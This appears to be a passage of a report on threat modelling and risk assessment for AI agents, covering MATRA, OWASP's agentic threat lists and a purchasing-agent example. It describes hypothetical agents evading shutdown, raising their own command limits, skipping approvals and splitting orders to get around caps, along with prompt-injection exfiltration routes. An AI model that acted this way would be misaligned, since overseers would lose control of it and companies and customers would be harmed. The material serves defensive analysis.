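Catalogues such as MITRE's ATLAS suggest the opposite order, in which the team takes a known attack and looks for places in its own product where each step could happen. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues object that the team must then re-analyse the product for every new attack. The team also needs to see inside every system that the attack passes through, which it can't do if another company trained the model. In the asset-centric method, the team analyses the product once and can check later attacks against the same records.

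The method also helps specialists work together. A hardware engineer may know nothing about attacks on AI but can still report that a certain fault would let someone temporarily alter the weights of a running model. The comparison then shows which attacks this makes possible.

The contrast between the two approaches is a little overstated, because the second half of the asset-centric method still needs a catalogue of known attacks. A new kind of attack may go unnoticed until someone breaks it down and adds it to the catalogue. The method does save the team the work of checking each addition. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues themselves recommend combining the approaches.

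The eight types also suit a model better than an AI agent. An agent's instructions, memory and tool descriptions all count as parts of the input, and its logs roughly match monitoring results, but its credentials fit none of the types.

The paper's own example, an AI agent that writes programs in Rust, has the same difficulty. Three of its six listed assets fit none of the eight types well: the environment in which it runs commands, the user's code, and the credentials for a private library of software packages. Yet the main attack depends on these three. An attacker publishes a malicious package to the public library under the same name as one of the company's internal packages, then prompts the AI agent to use the internal one. The AI agent adds the name without specifying the private library. The build tool looks in the public library first, so the malicious code runs inside the company's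 project.

This attack requires the ability to start a build, which isn't among the nine capabilities either. A team applying the method to the purchasing AI agent would have to add credentials and connected systems as separate types, and add a capability for making them act.

### MATRA: from assets to a risk score

The asset-centric method shows which attacks are possible but not which to deal with first. *MATRA* (Modeling Attacks and Threats for Risk Assessment) adapts NIST's guide to risk assessment to produce a score for a particular AI agent in a particular setting (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026).

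Their case study uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal AI agent. They model a developer who runs a small online booking platform alone and uses OpenClaw on his own workstation. He gives it tasks through the messaging service Telegram, and it also reads and answers customers' emails. It can run commands, edit files and query the live database of all customers, bookings and invoices without asking for confirmation. The setting is invented but follows OpenClaw's documented features and default configuration.

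#### The four stages

In the first stage, system analysis, the analyst diagrams how data moves through the system and where it crosses a trust boundary, a point where data or authority passes between parties trusted to different degrees. The analyst then uses the diagram to list the assets. The booking platform has seven: credentials, messaging accounts, workspace files, conversation history and memory, the AI application itself, the database, and the platform's customers. Customers are included because an attacker who controlled the AI agent could send them fraudulent messages from an address they trust.

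The second stage is impact assessment. The analyst selects threat sources that have a motive and a way in. In this case, they are a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and accidents. For each asset, the owner then rates the business impact of a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high. Van hamme and colleagues derive nine scenarios from these ratings. Eight have a high impact, and the ninth, a poisoned memory, has a moderate one.

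In the third stage, the analyst draws an attack tree for each scenario, with the harm at the root. To steal customer records, an attacker must achieve two objectives, manipulating the model and getting the data out. Each objective branches into general techniques, which the analyst takes from catalogues such as OWASP's and ATLAS, and each technique branches into the specific routes that exist in this system. For example, prompt injection is a technique, and a support email is one of its routes.

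The last stage turns the tree into a number. For each route, the analyst compares the attacker's capability with the skill the route requires, then estimates the chance of success against the controls in place. Two lookup tables convert these ratings into a likelihood of low, moderate or high. An attacker will choose the easiest route to an objective, so each objective takes the likelihood of its likeliest route. All the objectives must succeed, so the scenario takes the likelihood of its least likely objective. Low, moderate and high count as 1, 2 and 3, and the final step is:

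Risk = likelihood × impact

#### Results

Van hamme and colleagues work through three of the nine scenarios in detail:

| Scenario | Threat source | Risk by default | Risk with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of customer records | Malicious customer | 9 | 9 with a network sandbox; 3 with limits on email recipients and links as well |
| Overloaded database | Competitor | 9 | 3 with limits on queries |
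| Corrupted booking records | Accident | 6 | 3 with read-only access |

In the first scenario, a customer sends a support email with an attachment that hides instructions for the AI agent to look up other customers' records and send them out. A sandbox that cuts commands off from the network leaves the score at 9. The email tool runs outside the sandbox, so the agent can still mail the records to the attacker. It can also put the records in the web address of an image in its reply to the developer, and Telegram fetches the image automatically. EchoLeak sent data out in a similar way.

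The score falls to 3 only when the developer also restricts whom the AI agent may email and strips encoded data from links in its output. The improvement comes entirely from making the data harder to send. The likelihood of a successful injection stays high because reading customers' emails is part of the AI agent's job.

The overloaded database needs a different defence. The competitor plants an instruction on a web page, and the AI agent responds by running a query that pairs every booking with every other one. The database stalls and takes down the booking site. A time limit on queries helps here, but a sandbox doesn't, because the AI agent needs access to the database to do its work.

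The third scenario has no attacker. The developer asks the AI agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a valid command but leaves out the condition that the bookings be unpaid, so the database cancels the paid ones too. Customers receive cancellation notices, and the payment system tries to refund completed transactions.

#### What the case study supports

MATRA is good evidence that security teams can adapt established risk assessment to AI agents. Its threat sources come from NIST, and both attack trees and the three-way rating of impact are older than language models. The AI-specific knowledge is mostly in the routes. The misread quote did not fit NIST's accidental sources because no individual had made the error. Van hamme and colleagues count failures of automated processes as accidental, alongside users' errors, so their version of the category covers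 a model's mistake.

The scores are less informative, because nobody attacked the modelled system and the ratings are expert judgements, as the paper acknowledges. Small changes in those judgements can change a score substantially. For example, stolen records score 3 only if the last step, getting the data out, is rated moderately difficult for a customer with little technical skill. If an analyst rated that step easy, the lookup tables would give a score of 6 with the same controls in place.

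The accident's score is also questionable. Accidental corruption of the database has a moderate impact rating, and only deliberate corruption has a high one, but MATRA gives each scenario the highest rating across all threat sources. With the moderate rating, the accident would score 4 instead of 6. The remedy, read-only access, would also stop the AI agent from cancelling bookings the developer wanted cancelled. Requiring him to confirm each change would let the agent cancel bookings and still catch some errors.

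Because the formula uses only the likeliest route to each objective, one open route and ten open routes can give the same score. Van hamme and colleagues therefore advise analysts to look at all feasible routes as well, but they concede that the formula may understate the risk when several moderate routes interact. They have applied MATRA to only one AI agent working alone, and they leave out threats specific to privacy.

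The asset list is also incomplete because it leaves out logs. It includes memory, but the matrix marks loss of memory's confidentiality as not applicable, even though this AI agent reads customers' emails and may keep what they contain. For the purchasing AI agent, the same marking would hide the possibility that a competitor's price leaks from a saved note.

Misalignment is missing too. The accident trees cover a model making mistakes, but none of the four threat sources is a model pursuing its own goal. The AI application appears only as an asset, even though its errors cause one of the three harms.

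### Salesloft Drift: stolen tokens

In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat product from the software company Salesloft. Businesses had connected Drift to their accounts on Salesforce, a platform for managing customer data. Drift accessed those accounts with OAuth tokens, which let one service act on another for a customer without the customer's password. Verizon, drawing on public information, reports that the attackers obtained the tokens, or the keys to generate them, and used them to steal customers' data from Salesforce.

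The attackers presented the tokens to Salesforce themselves, so they did not need to deceive Drift's model. In the four-part description, the attackers are the threat source, and using the tokens is the action. The tokens are a supporting asset, and the customer data is the primary asset. The AI product was only an asset in this breach because it took no harmful action. In the PocketOS deletion, by contrast, the AI agent found a token and used it.

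A filter for hostile text or an approval step for the AI agent's actions would not have stopped the Drift attackers, because their requests never passed through the model. Tokens that expire quickly and give access to only a few records would have limited the theft, as would an alarm for tokens used from unfamiliar addresses. A company that sees AI security mainly as a matter of the model's behaviour could easily overlook these measures.

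Verizon uses the case to show how breaches can pass through more than one supplier. The attackers got in at Salesloft and took data hosted by Salesforce. Third parties were involved in 48% of the year's breaches, up from 30% the year before. Verizon traces many of the cloud cases to problems that victims could have fixed, such as poor authentication, credentials that were not replaced in time, and users or service accounts with more rights than they needed.

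VERIS would split a theft like this between two of its axes. The asset would probably be a server, and the tokens would come under confidentiality, which lists credentials as a type of stolen data. An AI agent can't be recorded as a "Person", the category for staff whom attackers target, because Verizon's definition excludes AI chatbots. Attackers took credentials in 28% of breaches, but that figure doesn't show how many belonged to software.

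### Service accounts and machine identities

A machine identity is an account or key that a program uses to identify itself to other systems, like the purchasing AI agent's service account. Verizon recommends "special attention" to service and machine accounts, which it expects AI agents to use if such agents become common. This is a forecast, but some of the year's data supports the concern. Red teams, which attack an organisation with its consent to test its defences, often targeted misconfigured service accounts with weak passwords.

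Verizon measured how quickly third-party suppliers fixed security problems in their cloud systems, covering accounts of all kinds. Where multi-factor authentication, such as a code sent to a phone, was missing or badly set up, the suppliers fixed half of the problems within about a month. They took almost eight months to fix half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions. Multi-factor authentication is of little use to a service account, which has no person to enter the code, so the security of an AI agent's credentials depends more on the slower repairs to passwords and permissions.

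The delay is partly because excessive permissions are hard to recognise. Verizon notes that cloud systems divide permissions so finely that people under normal time pressure find it almost impossible to make informed decisions about them. The purchasing AI agent is easier, because the company can list the few things it has to do and remove every other permission.

Criminals also pay more for accounts with more permissions. Verizon examined offers from access brokers, who break into organisations and sell access to others. An ordinary account typically sold for about $700 and an administrator's for about $1,300. If buyers value AI agents' accounts in the same way, removing permissions an agent doesn't need would also make its credentials less attractive to steal.

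## When the AI agent is both threat source and asset

The purchasing AI agent belongs on both the company's list of assets and its list of threat sources. Each role calls for different measures.

### Programs that act and are acted on

Operating system designers faced this problem around 1970. People shared computers, so one user could damage another's files, by accident or on purpose. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, points out that the reasons for protecting users from one another apply just as strongly to programs.

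He describes permissions with an access matrix. Each row is a domain, a context in which a running program has certain powers. Each column is an object that needs protection, such as a file. The cell where they meet lists what the domain may do to the object.

Domains are also objects in this matrix, so each has a column as well as a row. Once a program has a column, others can hold rights over it. Lampson wanted this outside control because of a problem in the simpler system he describes first, where programs share nothing and communicate only through messages. Nobody in that system can force a program to do anything, or destroy it, so a runaway program goes on wasting resources.

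Later versions of the access matrix call anything with a row a subject. Graham and Denning refined the matrix in 1972, and Purdue University's lecture slides *Formalizing Access Matrices* show the Graham-Denning version with one row for each subject and one column for each subject or object. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) defines the subjects as a subset of the objects, so in its model anything that can act can also be acted on.

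A small matrix for the purchasing company might look like this:

| Subject | Memory | Instructions | Ordering system | Service account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service account (used by the AI agent) | Read, write | Read | Place orders | None |
| Human buyer | Read | Read | Place and approve orders | None |
| Administrator | Read, restore | Read, write | Set limits | Change permissions, suspend |

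The service account has a row as a subject because the AI agent acts through it, and a column as an object because the administrator can suspend it. These roles don't contradict each other because each cell describes one relation between one subject and one object.

The "None" at the end of the first row matters because, in Graham and Denning's model, the owner of an object can delete other subjects' access to it. Purdue University notes that a subject should therefore not own itself. An AI agent that owned itself could remove the administrator's power to suspend its account.

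Lampson is less strict about this. One domain in his example matrix has owner and control rights over itself. He suggests a "protected" mark that stops one owner from removing another's access, mainly to keep a program under test from shutting out the debugger, the program that examines it for faults.

The matrix shows that the two roles are compatible, but it records only what the rules permit. It has no entries for weaknesses or harms, so it can't show when something the company protects has started doing damage.

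Companies have more experience with this double role in staff than in AI agents. ISO/IEC 27005 lists staff as supporting assets, while NIST classifies malicious insiders as threat sources. If a caller posing as the bank persuades a payroll clerk to change an account number, the clerk is first the caller's target and then the person who does the damage. Companies train clerks to recognise such calls and require a second signature in case the training fails, and they can do both without deciding whether the clerk is an asset or a threat source.

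Gekker and colleagues similarly describe the most advanced AI systems as both valuable targets for attackers and sources of new threats. But unlike a clerk, an AI agent can be copied, and its memory is a file that others can edit. People can also reasonably disagree about whether the agent includes that memory or its credentials.

### An incident as a chain of steps

The four-part description has one place for each role. If an outsider manipulates an AI agent and the agent then does harm, a single description has to leave out one of the agent's two roles, asset or threat source. Writing one description for each step solves this.

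Suppose the outsider in the supplier's mailbox sends a quote with a new hidden line, claiming that the auditors need the full vendor list, with bank details, in reply to the email. The AI agent looks up the records and sends them. A few weeks later, the outsider writes to the accounts department posing as another vendor, gives that vendor's old account number as proof of identity, and asks the company to pay into a new account.

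| Step | Threat source | Vulnerability | Action | Asset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outsider | The model may follow instructions in a supplier's email | Sends the hidden line | The AI agent's context |
| 2 | AI agent | Its account can read every vendor record and email them out | Sends the records | Vendor records |
| 3 | Outsider | Staff accept new bank details by email | Sends a false notice | The company's money |

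An asset in one step becomes the threat source in the next only if it can act. The AI agent, which can act, is the asset in the first step and the source in the second, and it has no part in the third. The vendor records are the asset in the second step, but they can't act, so in the third step they are only a means for the outsider. The access tokens that thieves stole from Drift were a means in the same way.

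An AI agent can be an asset in one step of an incident and a threat source in another, just as a wholesaler is the buyer in one transaction and the seller in the next. Recording the agent's role separately for each step captures both.

This removes much of the apparent conflict between the classifications. The proposal to treat AI agents as insiders describes the second step, where the agent misuses access that the company gave it, while calling the agent a victim describes the first step. Verizon's rule for partners, applied to AI agents, would make the agent a vector, which describes its role in the incident as a whole.

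The chain also shows where a control would work. If the model follows 5% of such texts and a filter on outgoing mail stops 90% of the resulting emails, 0.5% of attempts get the records out. But the filter's 90% rate has to be measured on emails the model sends after following such a text. A filter that blocks unknown addresses might do well in a general test and still fail here, because the outsider controls a mailbox the AI agent is supposed to write to.

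*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar distinction in a security test for AI agents. It classifies each risk by how it enters and by the harm it causes. Contaminated memory and poisoned skills, which are add-ons containing hidden malicious behaviour, each appear as both a way in and a harm. For example, contaminated memory is the harm if an email causes an agent to save a false note, but it is the way in if the false note is already in place when the test begins.

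Their results are a reason to record the intermediate steps. Across twelve models, the most damaging threats worked through stored information or over a long series of actions. A record that went straight from the email to the lost money would leave out the note, which the company might then never delete.

A chain can begin with the AI agent rather than an outsider. Li and colleagues include "intrinsic failures", in which an AI agent does harm because of its own limitations on an ambiguous or high-stakes task. The AI agent is then the source in the first row.

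The analyst still has to decide where the chain starts. Somebody broke into the supplier's mailbox before the first step, perhaps with a password stolen a year earlier. A reasonable rule is to start with the first step that the company could have prevented or detected. The chain is also less useful when no early step is harmful. When the AI agent revealed a competitor's price, it read and summarised the quotes as its job required, and only the email did damage.

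### When source and asset coincide in one step

In some steps, the same AI agent is both the threat source and the asset. For example, a buyer approves an urgent 7,000-euro order from a supplier by telephone and tells the AI agent to place it. The AI agent then saves a note that urgent orders from this supplier need no approval. The model drew this general rule from one exception, and nobody planted the note. Here the AI agent is the threat source, and its own memory is the asset. In June, the AI agent places an urgent 9,000-euro order that no buyer has seen.

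An AI agent can also damage its own settings. Suppose an agent maintains a company's servers and its account can edit configuration files, including the file that limits how many commands it may run. If the limit stops a repair halfway, the agent may raise the limit and continue. The company then loses a safeguard, even if the repair succeeds.

Copying weights requires more access. The purchasing AI agent can't do it because the developer holds the weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers could be exposed if the AI agent's account can read the folder where the weights are stored and send files outside. The original files would remain intact, but the company would lose confidentiality and control, because somebody else could run the copy, or it could run on a machine that the company can't switch off.

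In the access matrix, these cases correspond to rights that a subject has over itself. Harrison and colleagues note that their model does not prohibit such rights. A company can therefore look for them before an incident by listing which parts of an AI agent the agent's own account can read, change or copy.

Permission to change permissions needs the most care. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine, for every possible protection system, whether an unreliable subject could ever pass a right to someone who didn't already have it. Particular systems may still be analysable, and the paper gives an algorithm for one restricted class, though it describes that class as not very realistic. The safest course for a company is to prevent the AI agent from changing permissions, so that nobody has to work out what a long series of changes could lead to.

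A sufficiently detailed description always separates the threat source from the asset. When text produced by an agent's model changes the agent's memory file, the model is the source and the file is the asset. Even when developers train a model on its own output, the text comes from an earlier version of the weights than the one it alters. Analysts should use this finer description when they can.

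Naming two parts doesn't put a barrier between them, however. To protect its vendor records from outsiders, a company uses passwords and filters that they don't control. An AI agent that edits its own memory also controls its own check of the note, so the company has to add a barrier outside the agent's control. For example, the harness could hold new notes in a queue until a buyer approves them, and keep older versions of the memory where the service account can't write. The buyer could then reject the note about urgent orders, and the administrator could restore a version of the memory that predates it.

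### Which parts count as the AI agent

The chain has a gap that the table conceals. The asset in the first step is the AI agent's context, but the source in the second is the AI agent. They are the same thing only if the context is part of the AI agent. The answer changes with the boundary, as it does for other incidents:

| Incident | The model alone | Model, context, instructions and memory | Credentials and tools as well |
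|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider plants a false note in memory | The AI agent is unharmed; a file changed | The AI agent is the asset | The AI agent is the asset |
| The AI agent saves its own false note | Source only | Source and asset | Source and asset |
| A thief uses the service account's key | Not involved | Not involved | The AI agent is the asset |

The middle boundary is the most useful for identifying a source. A company can test a component by replacing it and running the task again. If the bad order disappears after the company empties the memory, the memory helped cause it. If the company issues a new key with the same rights, the model will normally request the same order, because the key determines what a request can achieve but has little influence on which request the model makes.

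A tool is partly inside the AI agent and partly outside it. For example, the function that places an order runs outside the model, but the harness puts a written description of the tool into the context, where it affects the output. An outsider who alters that description has therefore tampered with the AI agent, whereas altering the function is tampering with the ordering system.

No single boundary suits every purpose. The person responsible for keeping supplies moving needs the widest one, because a purchasing service cannot buy anything without credentials. An incident record can avoid the problem by naming the component each time. "AI agent's memory" is a better entry than "AI agent" because the company then knows what to restore.

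### An adapting source or a faulty device

A control that stops a faulty AI agent may not stop one that adapts. Suppose the company sets a limit of 500 filters per order. If the AI agent requests 4,000 because it misread a column, the order fails and somebody corrects it. If it is overbuying to avoid shortages, it may place eight orders of 500 instead.

Two papers offer formal ways to tell such systems apart. Both use "agent" for any system that pursues a goal, with or without AI. Neither paper covers security incidents, so applying their tests to the purchasing AI agent goes beyond what either claims.

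#### Comparing two explanations

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. People predict a falling stone from physics, but they predict an animal by asking what it wants. The paper turns this into a comparison of probabilities. A "device" follows a fixed rule from inputs to outputs, while an "agent" chooses outputs that serve a goal, with occasional mistakes. If an observer starts out with no preference, then:

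Probability of a goal = G ÷ (G + D)

G is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system pursues a goal, averaged over the goals under consideration. D is the corresponding average if the system follows a fixed rule.

The experiment tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the balloons, and the possible rules depended on the triangle's last move and what was in front of it. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of a goal. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, a fixed rule was almost certain. When it moved randomly, the probability of a fixed rule was 92%, although neither explanation predicted the movement well.

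The answer depends on which explanations the observer allows. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Fixed rules explained this better than any single goal did, but allowing the goal to change explained it better still. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their definition relative. They also discuss a thermostat, which is about as easy to describe by rules as by a goal. Another of their examples is the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo. It can play well without searching ahead, yet it is far simpler to describe as trying to win than by its long list of weights. So a goal can be the better explanation of what an AI agent does even if the agent doesn't plan explicitly.

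Suppose the purchasing AI agent makes six errors in a row, and all six orders are too large. One explanation is careless reading, which would make an incorrect order too large half the time and too small the other half. The other is a goal of avoiding shortages, which would make nine out of ten incorrect orders too large. The probability that all six are too large is 0.9⁶, or 0.53, under the goal and 0.5⁶, or 0.016, under careless reading. The formula gives a 97% probability that the agent has the goal.

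That figure is only as reliable as the list of explanations. If the company adds a model that always reads the same column of larger numbers, the six orders no longer distinguish well between a goal and a fault, and the company needs another kind of evidence.

#### Changing the consequences

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that a comparison of this kind considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it has no goal. They propose that agents are systems that would change their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions affected the world differently. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

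The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left finds it with probability 0.30. If an experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is on the left with probability 0.9, these figures swap. A mouse that has learned of the change will go left, so the experimenter can conclude that it was going right to get the cheese.

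The purchasing company can run a similar experiment in a test system with no real suppliers. It gives the AI agent the same request several times and changes one fact at a time:

| Change | AI agent that misreads a column | AI agent that avoids shortages at any price |
|---|---|---|
| The quote returns to its old layout | Orders the right quantity | Still orders far too many |
| Delivery takes one day instead of six weeks | Still orders too many | Orders fewer, because a shortage is less likely |

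This separates the two explanations, which the six orders could not do. The AI agent must have the new delivery time in its context, or a lack of change would mean nothing. The company should also vary the wording and repeat each test, because a language model's output can change with phrasing that is irrelevant to any goal.

The definition is hard to apply to a language model. Kenton and colleagues say that an existing thermostat is not an agent, since it won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have built it differently had they known about the change. Similarly, in most systems trained by trial and error, the training process adapts but the policy it produces doesn't. The weights of the purchasing AI agent's model are fixed too, so on a strict reading only the developer's training process would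 count as an agent.

But Kenton and colleagues also say that people adapt when suitably informed, and that ordinary language is an easy way to inform them. An AI agent can receive such information through its context and may then act differently, even though its weights don't change. For security purposes, that is enough to treat it as a threat source that adapts. If its behaviour changes only when the developer retrains the model, the company should look to the developer for a remedy.

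#### What the tests leave open

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises more basic objections. It points out that the method of Kenton and colleagues relies on a distinction between ordinary variables and "mechanisms", which set how those variables behave, without defining a mechanism. Essentially the same causal model can contain an agent when drawn with mechanisms and none when drawn without them. The paper also calls the method theoretical rather than practical. The delivery-time experiment avoids the full method but gives up its guarantees.

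Neither test determines which components belong to the system. Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on the variables in the model. They show this with a training arrangement in which an "actor" chooses actions on the advice of a "critic" that predicts rewards. A detailed diagram of this arrangement contains two agents and a coarser one contains a single agent, and both are accurate.

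The paper's method can also merge parties that should stay separate. When a person and a robot share the same goal, it assigns all their decisions to one agent, which the paper treats as a mistake to fix. The method might likewise merge a dishonest buyer with an AI agent that faithfully carries out his fraud, and the company would then fail to identify the person it needs to dismiss.

The company may have to choose controls before it knows whether the AI agent is faulty or adapting to its limits. Treating a faulty agent as an adapting one leads to some unnecessary monitoring, while treating an adapting agent as a faulty one leaves a limit that the agent can get around. If the agent can spend large sums or change permissions, the second mistake is usually worse, so the company should limit the total as well as each order. A cap of 500 filters a month would stop the eight small orders whatever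 their cause.

### Counting each loss once

Many companies keep a risk register, a list of known risks with an estimated cost and a person responsible for each. An AI agent that is both a threat source and an asset can easily appear in it twice.

Suppose text written by outsiders causes the purchasing AI agent to disclose vendor records 1.5 times a year on average, and the agent's own mistakes cause another 0.5 disclosures. Each disclosure costs 40,000 euros, so the expected loss is 80,000 euros a year. In the risk register, the security team enters "outsider manipulates AI agent" at 60,000 euros, and the purchasing department enters "AI agent discloses vendor records" at 80,000 euros. The register totals 140,000 euros because both entries include the 60,000 euros from manipulation.

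The error also affects what the company buys. A filter that halves the number of successful manipulations would save 30,000 euros a year. An analyst who halves both lines would expect it to save 70,000, and would wrongly approve a filter costing 50,000.

The register should record the cost at the step where the loss occurs and list the causes beneath it, with 60,000 euros for manipulation and 20,000 for the AI agent's own mistakes. The first step should get its own cost only for damage that stops there, such as the hours an administrator spends cleaning the memory. Deleting the purchasing department's line instead would leave out the 20,000 euros from mistakes, while deleting the security team's line would keep the total right but leave nobody able to tell how much a filter would save.

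### Stopping an AI agent that the company needs

The two roles conflict most during an incident. The purchasing service should stay available because it is an asset, but it should also stop because it may cause harm. A purchasing manager and a security manager can therefore give the administrator opposite orders while each is doing their job properly.

A rough calculation can sometimes settle whether to stop an AI agent that may have been manipulated. Suppose stopping it costs the company 400 euros an hour in late supplies, and a manipulated agent would lose the company 5,000 euros an hour. Stopping it is worthwhile if the probability of manipulation is above 400 ÷ 5,000, or 8%. If the agent orders medicines for a hospital and stopping it costs 4,000 euros an hour, the threshold rises to 80%. The losses should include harm to others, which can be the larger part, as it was when AI agents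 under test attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

Often the company can stop one step of the chain and leave the rest running. An administrator could withdraw the AI agent's permission to place orders and send email but let it keep reading quotes and drafting orders for a buyer to place. If this costs only 100 euros an hour and prevents the whole loss, it is worth doing at a probability of 2%, so it is a sensible first response to a weak suspicion. It would not be enough if the agent's memory might be contaminated, because the error could reach the buyer through the drafts.

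The administrator should first withdraw the AI agent's permissions, then copy its memory and logs, and only after that restore an older version of the memory. Restarting the agent can destroy the context that would explain what it did, unless the harness has logged that context.

All of this requires a way to stop the AI agent without relying on it. Lampson's runaway program was out of control because nobody held any rights over it. A company could accidentally recreate his problem, for instance by letting an AI agent handle the help-desk requests that staff use to suspend accounts, including its own. Suspending the agent's account also doesn't stop a copy of its weights from running on somebody else's machine.

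The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked AI incident response plans third among the most cost-effective projects in AI security. A plan for the purchasing AI agent could fit on one page. It would name who may suspend the account at night, which permissions to withdraw first, and which buyers will place orders by hand until morning.

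## Threat lists and layer models from industry and government

Before anyone can plan how to stop the purchasing AI agent, somebody has to think about how it could go wrong. Since 2025, security groups, companies and government agencies have published lists of possible threats. A security team can go through one of these lists and check whether each threat could occur in its own company.

OWASP names threats, MAESTRO divides an AI system into layers, Microsoft sorts failures, and government agencies group risks. These schemes also differ on where to put an AI agent that causes harm without an attacker, as the purchasing AI agent does when it misreads a quote or overbuys to avoid shortages.

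### OWASP's numbered threats

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) is a guide to threats and mitigations for builders and defenders. It first listed fifteen threats, T1 to T15, and version 1.1 added two more in December 2025. OWASP drew on work by NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance, academics and vendors, then used a diagram of an AI agent's usual components to find threats that are new or that AI agents make worse. OWASP covers ordinary software flaws in its other lists.

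A team reaches the threats through six questions:

| Question | Threats to consider if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does the AI agent work out its own steps? | T6 goal manipulation; T7 misaligned and deceptive behaviours; T8 untraceability |
| Does it rely on stored memory? | T1 memory poisoning; T5 cascading hallucinations |
| Does it act through tools or other systems? | T2 tool misuse; T3 privilege compromise; T4 resource overload; T11 unexpected code execution; T16 protocol abuse; T17 supply chain compromise |
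| Does it rely on authentication? | T9 identity spoofing |
| Does it need people in order to work? | T10 overwhelmed human reviewers; T15 human manipulation |
| Does it work with other AI agents? | T12 communication poisoning; T13 rogue agents; T14 human attacks on multi-agent systems |

The answer to the first five questions is yes for the purchasing AI agent, since a buyer has to approve orders above 5,000 euros. The agent works alone, so the team can skip the last row. OWASP avoided a formal method here because it thinks such methods can deter newcomers.

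The numbered entries mix different kinds of things. "Rogue agents" is a threat source, and "memory poisoning" is an action against an asset. "Untraceability" is mostly a vulnerability, because OWASP attributes it to poor logging, and "resource overload" is close to a consequence. Mixing these categories does little harm in a checklist, but it causes problems when a company uses the numbers to record incidents.

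Harm without an attacker belongs mainly under T7, which OWASP defines in two ways. In its main table, T7 arises when AI agents develop misaligned strategies "without direct malicious input". In the detailed description, T7 occurs when attackers exploit prompt injection or an AI system's tendency to bypass constraints. The overbuying AI agent fits the first definition but only partly fits the second, because although it may bypass constraints, no attacker exploits that tendency.

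OWASP's five scenarios for T7 support the table, because none of them mentions an attacker. In one, a trading system makes unauthorised trades to meet a profit target. In another, an AI agent changes its own availability target to avoid being shut down. The scenarios are not equally strong evidence. One is a report of a military drone that treated its operator's abort command as an obstacle, but the US Air Force colonel who told that story in 2023 later said it was a thought experiment.

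The misread quote doesn't fit well anywhere on the list. The T7 table excludes "random error". T5 covers false information that an AI agent generates, but only once memory, tools or other AI agents have reinforced it, which doesn't happen when a wrong quantity goes straight into one order. OWASP covers ordinary false output under "misinformation" in a separate list for language model applications. A purchasing department that used only the list for AI agents could therefore overlook its most ordinary risk.

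### The Top 10 for Agentic Applications

On 9 December 2025, OWASP published a list shorter than the one of seventeen threats, covering the ten risks it considers most critical, coded ASI01 to ASI10. OWASP (2025) says that more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners contributed. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the launch announcement by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), says the reviewers included people from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

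| Entry | Incident named in the launch announcement |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | None |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Auto-GPT |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | None |
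| ASI08 Cascading failures | None |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | None |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | Replit |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that these ten "are not theoretical risks", but name no incident for four of them. EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers. In the Amazon Q case, an attacker planted a prompt in a coding assistant's public code repository, telling the assistant to wipe the user's system. Amazon unknowingly shipped it in an update to thousands of developers, but the prompt didn't run as intended. The Replit incident did destroy data.

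The evidence has improved since then. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, OWASP listed plausible threats in its 2025 report on the state of AI agent security, but lists numbered vulnerabilities, vendor advisories and breach reports in the 2026 edition. In one case from March 2026, users downloaded a malicious version of LiteLLM, a package that connects many AI agent frameworks to language models, nearly 47,000 times in the three hours it was available.

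A company would use the Top 10 to decide what to look at first. OWASP links the entries to its other lists and to AIVSS, its scoring system for AI weaknesses. Each entry also includes mitigations. For tool misuse, *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) recommends narrow tool permissions, sandboxes and approval for each action.

The short list has the same gap for honest mistakes. Sotiropoulos introduces ASI02 as an AI agent using valid tools in harmful ways, which would cover the misread quote, but then explains that attackers influence which tool the agent uses or how the agent uses it. ASI08 allows for a mistake because it starts from "a single fault or malicious event", but as with T5, the fault has to spread, here from one AI agent to others. The purchasing AI agent's wrong order would qualify if a second AI agent saw that 4,000 filters were arriving and rented a warehouse for them.

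### What makes an AI agent "rogue"

"Rogue agents" appears on both OWASP lists, but its meaning changed between them. On the longer list, T13 covers malicious or compromised AI agents that an adversary has introduced or taken over, and it applies only where several AI agents work together. T13 therefore excludes an AI agent that overbuys because of its training, as well as any AI agent that works alone.

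In the launch announcement, Sotiropoulos and colleagues list misalignment first under ASI10, followed by concealment and self-directed action. In a later talk, Sotiropoulos defines the entry as an AI agent that "becomes misaligned or compromised" and acts independently. The causes he gives include repeated injections, compromised components and "behavioural drift", which requires no attacker. But an overview slide in the same talk, marked as release-candidate wording, still uses "compromised or malicious".

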